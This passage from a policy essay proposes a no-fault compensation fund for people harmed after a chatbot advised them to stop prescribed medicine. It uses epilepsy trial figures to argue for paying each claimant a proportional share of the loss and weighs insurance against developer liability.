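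Insurance can also make a company less careful, because someone else pays for its mistakes. Trout finds that insurers reduce harm only when their risk controls outweigh that effect. These include charging riskier companies more, leaving part of each loss with the insured company, and refusing to cover companies that ignore safety standards. He expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that hurt outsiders, and much less with small risks and injuries to a product's own customers, because customers already put some pressure on the seller. By that reasoning, insurers would do more to protect the cyclist than the man with epilepsy. Small medical apps that could not pay damages may be an exception.

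Insurance probably cannot replace liability either, as Weil and Arnold (2025) point out in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*. A company that never has to pay for the harm it causes has no reason to insure against it.

### A fund for the medication case

A fund for injuries like the man's could start by accepting only claims for hospital treatment, lasting injury or death after a chatbot advised someone to stop or change a prescribed medicine. The injured person or the family would submit the chat log, pharmacy records and hospital notes, and the company would have to supply the log if the claimant had lost it. A pharmacist would first check whether the answer contradicted standard guidance, which alone would remove most weak claims without a hearing. Third parties such as the cyclist could apply using the driver's records.

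The fund would pay medical bills, a share of lost earnings and a fixed amount for pain and suffering, and charge each developer for the harm its answers caused. The legislature would have to decide whether injured people could still sue. If they could sue after seeing the fund's offer, those with large, strong claims would go to court, and developers would pay for both systems. If they could not sue, the man would give up the chance of a jury award in return for a smaller but more likely payment.

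The hard part is deciding what caused the harm without a court trial. A British clinical trial that the Medical Research Council published in 1991 shows why. It followed 1,013 people with epilepsy who had gone at least two years without a seizure, and had half of them slowly stop their drugs. Within two years, about 41 percent of those assigned to stop had a seizure, against 22 percent of those assigned to continue. So of every 41 people who had a seizure after stopping, 22 would probably have had one anyway, and stopping the drugs accounts for the other 19, or 46 percent.

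On those figures alone, a court that requires causation to be more likely than not would reject all 41 claims, including the 19 valid ones. A fund can instead pay each person 46 percent of the loss. The payments add up to 19 full losses, so the developer pays for the harm that stopping the drug caused, even though nobody knows which 19 people it hurt. British nuclear employers and unions have used a similar method since 1982 for workers with cancer. Their scheme pays partial compensation when there is at least a 20 percent chance that radiation caused the disease, and full compensation when the chance is 50 percent or more.

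The percentage should depend on timing. The man stopped at once, which is more dangerous than reducing the dose gradually, as people in the trial did. Withdrawal is much more likely to have caused a seizure three days after his last pill than one a year later. Using a table, the fund could presume causation for seizures in the first two weeks and pay a falling share for later ones. Neurologists would have to set the shares from limited evidence and revise them as more claims came in, as the vaccine programme has done with its table.

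No trial can show whether the man would have stopped taking the drug anyway because it made him drowsy. The fund could presume that he relied on the chatbot if he asked it before stopping and his pharmacy records show no refills afterwards. Some people who had already decided to stop would then receive money, unless they had said so in the chat.
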